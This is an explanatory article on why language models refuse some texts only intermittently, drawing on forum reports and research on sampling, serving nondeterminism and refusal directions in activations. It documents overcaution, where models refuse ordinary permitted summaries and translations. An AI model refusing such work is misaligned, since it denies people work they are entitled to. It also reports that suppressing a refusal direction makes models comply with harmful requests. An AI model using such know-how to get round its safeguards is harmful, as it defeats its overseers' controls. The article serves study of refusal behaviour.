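# Why language models refuse some texts only sometimes, and why such texts are hard to evaluate

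## What it means for a text to be refused only sometimes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some tasks. Developers train the models to turn down requests they consider harmful, and many also add separate filters that can block a request or cut off an answer. Ordinary requests to summarise a news story, translate a court ruling or rate an essay can also fail because of what the text contains. Sometimes a request fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next. This makes the text hard to evaluate, because getting any assessment at all depends partly on chance.

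In August 2025, a developer posting as Hunter described intermittent refusals in a thread on Apple's developer forum titled *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*. He was building a news app on Foundation Models, the framework that lets apps use the language model on an Apple device, and he wanted summaries of articles from major outlets. Apple had recently added a mode that relaxes its safety filters, called guardrails, for tasks that turn one text into another. With that mode on, the filters stopped raising errors, but the model itself often declined in a single sentence. Some of the same articles went through when he turned the mode off and asked for output in a fixed structure. He ended up running much of his content twice because he couldn't predict which pass would work.

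This is one user's account. He gave no counts, and his two passes used different settings, so they don't show that an identical request can sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. He saw the problem most consistently on political stories, but also on rumours about Apple products, which he found odd.

### What counts as a refusal

Hunter had told the model to give a reason whenever it failed, and he copied some of the reasons into his post. One was "unsafe content" in an article about a political figure's possible influence over the Federal Reserve board. Another was that an article mentioned Visual Lookup, an Apple image-recognition feature, without detailing how it integrates with iOS 26. A third was that the article was biased and opinionated, although Hunter had asked only for a neutral summary.

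The Federal Reserve refusal was based on safety grounds, and the Visual Lookup refusal on missing information. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts such refusals into "should not" and "cannot". The "cannot" group includes missing context, as when a user asks for a bug fix without supplying the program. A refusal can belong to both groups, as when a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) treats declining to answer from flawed or insufficient material as a separate skill. It tested more than 30 models and found that even frontier models got the decision right less than half the time when the material spanned several documents. The reason for a refusal matters when judging a text, because missing information may be a real defect of the article or the question, whereas a model can refuse a complete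 and accurate article on safety grounds.

The stated reason is weak evidence of which kind of refusal occurred. Apple's engineer told Hunter not to treat the model's explanation as an accurate error message, because the model generates it probabilistically like any other text. A response can also begin with a refusal and then give the answer, or appear to comply without giving it. For that reason, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses by whether they complete all of the task, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. The study tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts. Of the responses that completed none of the task, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason.

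A refusal is a response in which the system declines all or part of a task. The model may write the refusal itself, or a safety classifier (a separate model or component that scores inputs or outputs for risk) may stop the request. Counting partial refusals as refusals affects how inconsistent a model appears. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, twenty times per model, and labelled each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. When he merged partial answers with refusals, the figure fell to 11.4%, so much of the apparent inconsistency was between refusals and partial answers.

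The refusal rate of a text is the probability that the system refuses one fixed request about that text, under stated settings. In symbols, for a text *t*, a request *q* and a system *s*:

$$r(t,q,s) = P(\text{refusal} \mid t, q, s)$$

A benchmark drawn from court work illustrates that all three arguments matter. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models to summarise and translate 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences. Both are legitimate tasks that court staff perform daily. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7.0% of the translations, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2% and 6.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B refused none. The output language also made a difference, as Llama refused 13.6% of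 translations into French but only 1.9% of translations into German. Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it attached a warning or caveat to 26.5% of its translations. These translations count as answers, though a court clerk presumably would not want the added text.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports a similar spread for false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the system's own rules allow. The study prompted models to take on various personas. The average false refusal rate was 14.68% for judging offensiveness, 5.64% for judging politeness, and 1.37% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the offensiveness task, rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 87.36%.

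A boundary text is a text whose refusal rate, for a given task and system, is well above 0 and well below 1. The same article can be a boundary text when one model summarises it and never be refused when another translates it, so the statement "this article gets refused" is incomplete without the task and the system.

### Three kinds of "sometimes"

People who report that a model refuses a text only sometimes may be describing any of three situations.

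A text is a boundary text in the sense defined above only if the outcome varies across identical requests, with the text, wording, model and settings all fixed. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every prompt three times and found this variation. It also occurs in commercial systems. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent previously refused prompts to six production models four more times each and found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that drew both refusals and non-refusals. On Apple's forum, a contributor to the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported that guardrail errors on harmless song analysis came and went across identical requests.

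**Different wordings of the same request get different responses.** *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines harmless prompts where a model accepts one phrasing and rejects a close paraphrase, and finds that a model's overall rate of false refusals can hide this inconsistency. In one arm of *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models refused 31% of requests about doctors and 40% of those about nursing homes, and nearly all of the variation came from the phrasing. Models never refused one wording, framed as a request for a list, in any field. They refused two others, framed around advice and trust, 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. In the same Apple thread, a developer says he solved his problem by asking the model to summarise "the text" instead of "the content".

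A system can refuse one wording of a request every time and accept another every time. Neither wording is then refused only sometimes, but a user who rephrases between attempts will still think the system's refusals are unpredictable.

**Different versions or settings give different responses.** Hunter's two passes are one example. Another comes from the developer of a health app, who reported in the thread *Foundation Models* that its summaries of users' glucose and menstrual-cycle data worked on iOS 26 but failed on iOS 27 beta 2. He says the device, code and prompts were the same, every prompt now failed, and the refusals came from the model, not the guardrails. Another developer, in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, described a similar break between iOS 26.3 and 26.4. A later version can also accept a prompt that an earlier one blocked. One user found that the question "What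 is the capital of France?" triggered the guardrails in beta 3 and worked in beta 4. These are complaints from individual users, not controlled tests, though the health app developer's comes fairly close to one.

The kinds are easy to mix up, even in a careful experiment. Larsen's twenty runs per prompt used five random seeds (the starting values for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Temperature is the sampling setting that controls how often the model picks a token (a word or piece of a word) other than the most likely one. Across all twenty runs, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label, depending on the model. Within the five runs at the highest temperature, between 12.6% and 23.6% did. The whole gap can't be attributed to the change of settings, because twenty runs also offer more chances for a disagreement than five. The models were all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters,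 so the percentages don't apply to the large commercial systems.

### Why a source's overall rate is ambiguous

Evaluators often care less about one passage they give a model than about its source, which may be a document, outlet, archive or dataset. They would naturally report the share of requests about that source that the system refused, but that share omits important information.

Suppose someone sends one request about each of 100 passages from a source, and the system refuses 30% of the requests. The system might refuse the same 30 passages every time and never refuse the other 70, in which case the source contains no boundary texts. Or it might refuse each passage 30% of the time, in which case every passage is a boundary text, and the system would have refused a different 30 or so on another day. Both cases are consistent with the same overall refusal rate.

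Asking twice about each passage separates the two. If a passage has refusal rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the attempts disagree when the system refuses and then answers, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or answers and then refuses, with the same probability:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

Two rounds of testing match perfectly if the same 30 passages fail every time and the rest never fail. If every passage instead has a 30% chance of failing in each round, the two rounds disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of passages on average.

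If the same 30 passages fail every time, retrying doesn't help, and they stay missing from any judgement about the source. If every passage fails 30% of the time, three attempts leave only 2.7% of passages (0.3³) without an answer.

Real sources will usually fall somewhere in between, and two attempts per passage are no longer enough to describe them fully. If 21 of 100 passages always fail, 18 fail half the time and 61 never fail, the overall failure rate is 30% and two rounds disagree on 9% of passages. Both figures are the same if 25 always fail, 50 fail a tenth of the time and 25 never fail. Two attempts measure the average amount of randomness, but it takes more repeats to find out which passages fail only sometimes, and how often.

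In the court benchmark, Wuhrmann and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes was stable from repeat to repeat and 27% was due to random sampling. On the same scale, the random part would be 0% for 30 fixed failures and 100% for a uniform 30% failure rate. Applied to the 100 passages, a random part of 27% would mean disagreement on roughly 11% of them (0.27 × 42%). The outcomes for those rulings were therefore much closer to fixed failures than to a uniform rate, though still partly random. The prompts also differed in task and language, so the stable part reflects those choices as well as the passages themselves.

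### The path of a request through a deployed system

A commercial deployment usually has several places where a request can be stopped, though so far we have treated the system as a single unit that either answers or doesn't.

An input check may screen the request first. On Apple's devices, according to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models*, this check covers the developer's instructions, the prompt and any calls to outside tools. If the request passes, the model reads it and writes a response, which may be a refusal in ordinary prose. An output check then screens the response, even when the input looked harmless. Hunter had relaxed the checks, so the remaining refusals came from the model itself.

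If the input check stops a request with probability *a*, the model refuses with probability *b* when a request reaches it, and the output check blocks an answer with probability *c*, the refusal rate is

$$r = 1-(1-a)(1-b)(1-c)$$

If three stages each refuse 10% of the time, independently of one another, the text is refused about 27% of the time. Someone who sees only whether a summary came back can't tell this apart from a single stage that refuses 27% of the time.

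In at least some systems, the stages leave different traces. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, listed three in documentation from September 2025: an error code when a request fails input validation, a special stop signal when a classifier intervenes while the answer is streaming, and plain text when the model itself declines. Plain-text refusals are harder to count because, as Apple's engineer conceded to Hunter, software can't always distinguish them from answers. A person, a rule or another model therefore has to label the responses, and this refusal judge also makes mistakes.

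Some systems have a final step called fallback, which passes a refused request to another model to answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that only a classifier's refusal triggers this step, and that the response names the model that produced it. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the substitute model. A user who asks again in that conversation may therefore be testing a different model from the one they chose.

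## Randomness in sampling and serving

A language model writes its response one token at a time. The software first splits the request, including any article the user has pasted in, into tokens. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new scores from the extended text, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the response.

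Temperature changes how likely each token is to be drawn. Before applying softmax, the software divides every score by the temperature, *T*. A value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At *T* = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one, which is called greedy decoding.

### Why the opening matters

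Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early random choice can determine the whole response. Once a response begins "I'm sorry, but I", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation. If the first few tokens happen to be "The article describes", a summary will probably follow.

Safety training seems to reinforce this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that, in models of the time, such training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Those tokens therefore largely determine whether the response to a harmful request stays a refusal, as *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) points out. Refusals also tend to start alike. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Howard, Su and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on a standard set of harmful prompts with greedy decoding,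 and 87 of its 91 refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I".

A model can be trained to commit later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes early commitment as the norm, but it trains a model to assess the request before deciding what to do. In that model, the effect of the training spreads over the whole assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision. Models that reason at length before replying may behave similarly. If so, a random draw anywhere in the reasoning could change the outcome.

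### A two-way model of the choice

Suppose that only two tokens can open the response. One starts a refusal and has score *z*<sub>R</sub>, and the other starts an answer and has score *z*<sub>A</sub>. Write *m* for the difference, *z*<sub>R</sub> − *z*<sub>A</sub>. Softmax then gives the probability of refusing as

$$p = \frac{e^{z_R/T}}{e^{z_R/T}+e^{z_A/T}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-m/T)}$$

At temperature 1, *m* is the log-odds of refusing, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering. When *m* is zero, refusing and answering are equally likely. The table gives *p* for a few values of *m*.

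| Log-odds *m* | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 62% | 56% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 38% | 44% |

A text with *m* = 0.5 is slightly on the refusal side of the boundary between refusal and answer. With the same model, the system refuses it 62% of the time at temperature 1 and 84% of the time at temperature 0.3. Small edits change the refusal rate most when a text is near the boundary. At temperature 1, an edit that lowers *m* by 1 would cut this text's refusal rate from 62% to 38%, so the usual outcome would switch from refusal to answer. The same edit to a text with *m* = 4 would lower the rate from 98% to 95%, a change that would take many repeats to notice.

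Real models can begin a refusal or an answer in many ways. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates the probability of refusal by listing typical refusal openings, multiplying the token probabilities within each one, and adding the products. Even a good list misses some refusals, and a single opening misses more. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of the opening "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The proxy accounted for about 88% of the refusals in the paper's labelled data, but it separated refusals from answers only moderately well (a score of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

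The number of possible openings also changes the effect of temperature. A model might have one way to open a refusal, with probability 40%, and six ways to open an answer, with probability 10% each. It would then refuse 40% of the time at temperature 1, 94% at *T* = 0.3 and 25% at *T* = 2. With greedy decoding it would always refuse, because the refusal is the likeliest single opening. The two-way formula, given the same 40%, would predict only 21% at *T* = 0.3. So it's a mistake to set the temperature to zero to find out what a model usually does with a text, because it may always refuse at zero even if it usually answers at ordinary settings.

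Howard and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The researchers tested seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should have answered. At *T* = 2, samples preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and 84% for the worst combination of model and dataset. Most applications use a much lower temperature, so the loss of about 8% of refusals is closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate of what ordinary users see.

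### Why output can vary at temperature 0

Even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, identical requests often produce different responses because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions matters. If you add 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtract 10<sup>20</sup>, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If you subtract 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then add 0.1, the result is 0.1. A model performs many additions to score a single token, so a different order gives slightly different scores.

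The load on a server slightly alters the scores a model computes for your request, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). To save time, the server processes requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The paper argued that a more common explanation, that the parallel processors inside a graphics chip might finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong, since repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gives exactly the same bits every time. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small numerical differences build up across the layers of a model and from one token to the next until an output token changes.

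The company, an AI developer, tested this by asking Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix made processing slower. One test job took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the better of two fixed versions.

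Serving software has since begun to include the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program, later the same month. The fix doesn't cover everything, because the number and type of graphics chips and the numerical precision also affect the output, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *DiFR* (2025) adds that real deployments often mix chip types and software versions. It also notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, the other requests in the batch can influence which parts a token goes through. Fixing the random seed doesn't help with any of this, because it makes the random draws repeatable but doesn't change the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

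### How much the arithmetic affects refusals

The Feynman test didn't involve refusals, and its responses diverged only well after the point where a refusal would normally start. At temperature 0, serving noise can turn a refusal into an answer only if the two are almost equally likely at the token where the response commits to one of them.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise directly. They ran exam questions through four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times per configuration, in batches with other questions. Around 90% of the token probabilities they tracked stayed within 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%. The noise in the underlying scores was about the same for all tokens, but it shifted the probabilities noticeably only when they lay between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. This is for the same reason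 that an edit that shifts *m* by one unit matters at 62% and hardly at all at 98%. These were ordinary questions on a single chip, so the size of the shifts may differ elsewhere, but the pattern follows from softmax.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, studied refusals specifically. The first part of the study ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 with different batch sizes. Labels from an automatic scorer changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the control questions. But a manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though the exact figure is uncertain because only one person did the review.

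Across 15 models, the automatic flip rate on safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose output changed more overall also changed their refusals more, while the type of safety training made no detectable difference. In the most direct test of the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had appeared to change. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard kernels, and none changed with kernels that don't depend on batch size.

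Batching can change whether a model refuses, but it seems to do so rarely, at least in small models at temperature 0. When a commercial chatbot refuses an article on one attempt in three, ordinary sampling is a more likely cause than server load, provided that the model itself writes the refusals.

### Larsen's repeated runs

Larsen measured how sampling and serving together affect refusals in four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. He used 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two widely used test sets. He ran each prompt twenty times on each model, across temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, which produced 70,080 responses. Two other language models judged whether the responses were refusals, one for a close look at Llama and one for the comparison of all four models.

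To describe each prompt he defined a Safety Stability Index. If *n<sub>c</sub>* of the *N* responses to a prompt carry label *c* (refusal, partial answer or compliance), then

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

An index of 1 means all the responses got the same label. The lowest possible value is about one third, for an even three-way split. One of Larsen's prompts drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, which gives 0.5. He called a prompt unstable if its index fell below 0.8.

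Many of the 18–28% of prompts that changed label did so only rarely. By this stricter measure, 6.7% to 12.0% of all prompts were unstable, depending on the model. The other prompts that changed label had one, two or perhaps four responses out of twenty whose label differed from the rest.

As expected, labels varied more at higher temperatures. Averaged over the four models, the share of prompts that changed label among five runs at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. More than half of that rise occurred by temperature 0.3. The mean index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because most prompts got the same label every time at any temperature.

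He also tested how reliable a single response is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen response matched the majority label of all twenty responses 92.5% of the time. Using three responses raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. When he held the temperature fixed and compared a single response with the majority label of five runs, the two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

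The 92.5% agreement is high mainly because most of the prompts were easy. Under the same judge, 68% of prompts never changed label, so any single response to them matches the majority label. All the mismatches come from the other 32%, where a single response differed from the majority about 23% of the time (7.5 ÷ 32). The comparison also slightly overstates agreement, because the response being checked is one of the twenty used to determine the majority.

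### Flips that come from the judge

In Larsen's tests, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model, far more than Kadadekar's 0.16%. Larsen's method allowed more disagreement because it used three labels instead of two outcomes and five runs instead of a pair, but part of the gap comes from the judge.

Larsen checked this by looking for prompts where all five responses at temperature 0 were identical to the last character. Llama had 643 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to just one. Qwen 2.5 had only 154, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. Since the responses to each of those nine prompts were identical, at least 9 of the 81 flips he counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 were measurement errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it alone could produce about 51 flips. That's a rough extrapolation, since prompts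 with identical responses may not be typical of the rest. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

The main limits on generalizing these results are that the models were small and that every prompt asked for something harmful. Asking for a summary of a court ruling or a news story is quite different.

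### More draws find more flips

It's tempting to compare flip rates between studies, but a flip rate depends on how many times the researchers asked. If a text has refusal rate *r*, the probability that *n* independent attempts include at least one refusal and at least one answer is

$$P(\text{both outcomes}) = 1-(1-r)^n-r^n$$

If the system refuses a text 5% of the time, the chance of seeing both a refusal and an answer is 23% with 5 attempts and 64% with 20. A researcher who makes 20 attempts is therefore almost three times as likely to report a flip as one who makes 5, even with the same text, model and settings. More attempts make the estimated refusal rate more precise (a later section covers confidence intervals) but don't systematically raise it.

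Howard and colleagues found that at *T* = 2, an average of 8.1% of individual samples failed to preserve a refusal the model gave under greedy decoding. But when they drew ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

If every refused prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each sample, about 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten samples. The observed share was much lower in every model. Garbled responses may explain some of the gap, because they are neither refusals nor coherent answers. The rest of the gap must arise because the lost refusals are concentrated in a subset of prompts, as expected if most prompts are far from the boundary and a few are close to it.

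### Where the log-odds come from

Random draws explain why a text with *m* near zero gets different responses on different days, but not why *m* is near zero for that text when it is 4 for the article next to it. Temperature rescales *m*, and serving noise shifts it slightly, but the model computes its starting value from the text and the request. In Larsen's data, the unstable prompts clustered in particular kinds of request, which wouldn't happen if chance affected all prompts alike.

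*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports a test on Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the same forty digits with the same answers in two formats. The digits drew no refusals when written compactly, but drew refusals 44% of the time when written with spaces. The refusals arrived as a stop signal with no text, which suggests that a check on the prompt produced them before the model wrote anything. If so, the sampling formula doesn't apply to them.

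Even when the model itself writes the refusal, much of the outcome is settled before it samples the first token. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. For all seven models, the classifier predicted almost perfectly whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal.

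## How the decision to refuse is represented inside the model

Howard and colleagues could predict a refusal before the model had written anything, because the numbers it computes from the prompt already differ between prompts it will refuse and prompts it will answer.

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token in the prompt has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses and updates. The list typically has thousands of entries, so you can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how far the point lies along the direction. The activations at each token also depend on all the earlier tokens, so those at the end of a prompt can reflect a whole article as well as the request to summarise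 it.

The activations a model computes while reading a prompt are the same each time the prompt is sent, apart from serving noise. They may explain why the refusal rate is 40% for one article and zero for another, but they can't explain why one attempt with the same prompt failed and the next succeeded.

### Finding a refusal direction

The usual method starts with a set of harmful prompts that the model refuses and a set of harmless prompts that it answers. Researchers record the activations at one layer and one token position, average them within each set, and subtract:

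$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{answered}}$$

The result, **r**, is a candidate refusal direction. Two averages will always differ somewhere, even if the difference doesn't affect the response, so researchers also check that the direction influences behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2024. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and suppressing the direction made it comply with harmful ones. According to the short history in *Minionese* (2026), this first demonstration was in English.

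If refusal depends on a single direction, a boundary text is easy to describe. Write *a* for the text's score along the direction and *a*<sub>0</sub> for the score at which refusing and answering are equally likely. The log-odds from the sampling formula are then roughly

$$m \approx k\,(a - a_0)$$

where *k* is a positive constant. A boundary text has a middling score, with *a* close to *a*<sub>0</sub>. On this account, all boundary texts look alike on the one axis that matters. A court ruling and an article about Apple rumours would have about the same score if the model refused each of them half the time, and anything that lowered the score by the same amount would help both equally.

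### More than one direction

Later work found that this was too simple. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They required, among other things, that adding more of a direction steadily raise the probability of refusal. They found whole cones of directions that qualified, where a cone is the set of all directions you can make by adding positive amounts of a few basic ones, like the wedge between two arrows drawn on paper. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones built from as many as five basic directions. Larger Qwen models seemed to support more basic directions than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more activations per token (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

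Although the basic directions were at right angles to one another, they often don't work independently. A model's layers transform activations nonlinearly, so suppressing one direction in an early layer can weaken another in a later one. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still influenced refusal. The search used the same target responses throughout, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

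These experiments show which directions can produce a refusal when researchers manipulate the activations, but not which ones an ordinary news article activates. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, because it computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals. The directions differed, and those for refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals due to missing information or abilities. The distinction between "should not" and "cannot" therefore has some counterpart inside the model. But pushing the model along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. The paper attributes this to a common core of refusal features, with additional features specific to each category that shape the style of the refusal.

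*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two types of refusal using 213 matched sets of prompts. At every layer, activations were less similar between the knowledge-based and safety-based refusal prompts than between their matched controls. So shared wording in the prompts can't explain the resemblance between the two types.

False refusals seem to be especially hard to capture with one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more dimensions for false refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. The average direction for false refusals was also only partly aligned with the general refusal direction. A score derived from blatantly harmful prompts may therefore be a poor guide to why a model refuses a court ruling.

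If several directions contribute, a text can reach the boundary through a combination of small effects. Suppose a text starts with log-odds of refusal of −3, and a mention of drugs, a politician's name and a missing piece of context each add 1. The log-odds are then 0, and the model refuses half the time. Removing any one of these contributions lowers the log-odds to −1 and the refusal rate to 27% at temperature 1, so no single feature would explain the refusals. These numbers are invented, and the studies above don't establish that the effects of ordinary texts add up so neatly.

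### Harmful and refused are separate signals

The averaging method compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the difference between the two averages could represent the model's assessment of harm, its tendency to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmless prompts that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the response begins. The researchers also compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's text and the last of these fixed tokens.

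For each exception, they measured whether its activations were closer to the average for refused harmful prompts or to the average for answered harmless ones:

$$s = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused, harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{answered, harmless}})$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Harmless prompts that the model refused mostly fell on the harmless side at the end of the user's text, but they fell on the refused side at the end of the fixed tokens. The pattern held in all three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B), though in Llama 2 the refusal signal became strong only in later layers.

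The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama 3 refused questions about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment. Zhao and colleagues see such cases as support for an older hypothesis that superficial features of a prompt can trigger the refusal of a harmless request.

The separation between assessing harm and refusing isn't complete. A detector based on the harmfulness score classified a prompt as harmful if the score was positive. Among harmless prompts that the models had refused, it correctly classified 100% as harmless in Llama 2, 91.6% in Qwen2 and 78.5% in Llama 3. In Llama 3, about a fifth of these false refusals therefore came with a mistaken assessment of harm.

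To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 3, pushing harmless prompts along either direction produced refusals, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, which suggests that a signal of harm isn't always enough to cause a refusal. The researchers then added a question to each prompt, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

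This shows that the two directions do different things. It's weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is a refusal-like word, and pushing the model towards refusal might make that answer more likely regardless of the assessment.

Later papers support the basic distinction. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families, with the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) treats separate encoding as established. Zhao and colleagues more cautiously called their work an existence proof, because the two signals may be interleaved in ways they didn't examine.

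Zhao and colleagues also found that harm signals vary more by subject than refusal signals do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other risk categories, while its refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. This can be consistent with the 11 distinct refusal directions described above, because all of Zhao and colleagues' categories were safety risks, and the safety refusals in the other study also grouped together.

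### What the two-signal account predicts

With separate signals, a middling tendency to refuse can have different origins. Write *H* for the push towards refusal that comes from the harm signal and *C* for the push from everything else, such as alarming words. As a deliberately simple model, let

$$m = H + C - 3$$

A text that discusses a debatably harmful subject in plain language might have *H* = 3 and *C* = 0, while a harmless text full of alarming words might have *H* = 0 and *C* = 3. Both have log-odds of zero, so at temperature 1 the model refuses each of them half the time, and an evaluator can't tell them apart by repeating the request. Paraphrasing each text to remove the alarming words but keep the content would distinguish them, because the refusal rate would stay at 50% for the first text and drop to 5% for the second.

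The opposing signals in a boundary text must nearly cancel, because conflict alone doesn't make refusals intermittent. If the alarming words contributed 7 instead of 3, the signals would still conflict, but the model would wrongly refuse the harmless text 98% of the time.

Nobody has shown that boundary texts involve such a conflict. Zhao and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model refused them, not by how often. Testing this would require estimating refusal rates from many repeats in an open model, then checking whether texts refused about half the time have middling harm scores, low harm scores with high refusal scores, or some mixture.

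### Searching for prompts near the boundary

In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) used activations to search for harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse. When they plotted activations in two dimensions, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and falsely refused prompts often lay near the border between them. Their method, RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), selects prompts from that region.

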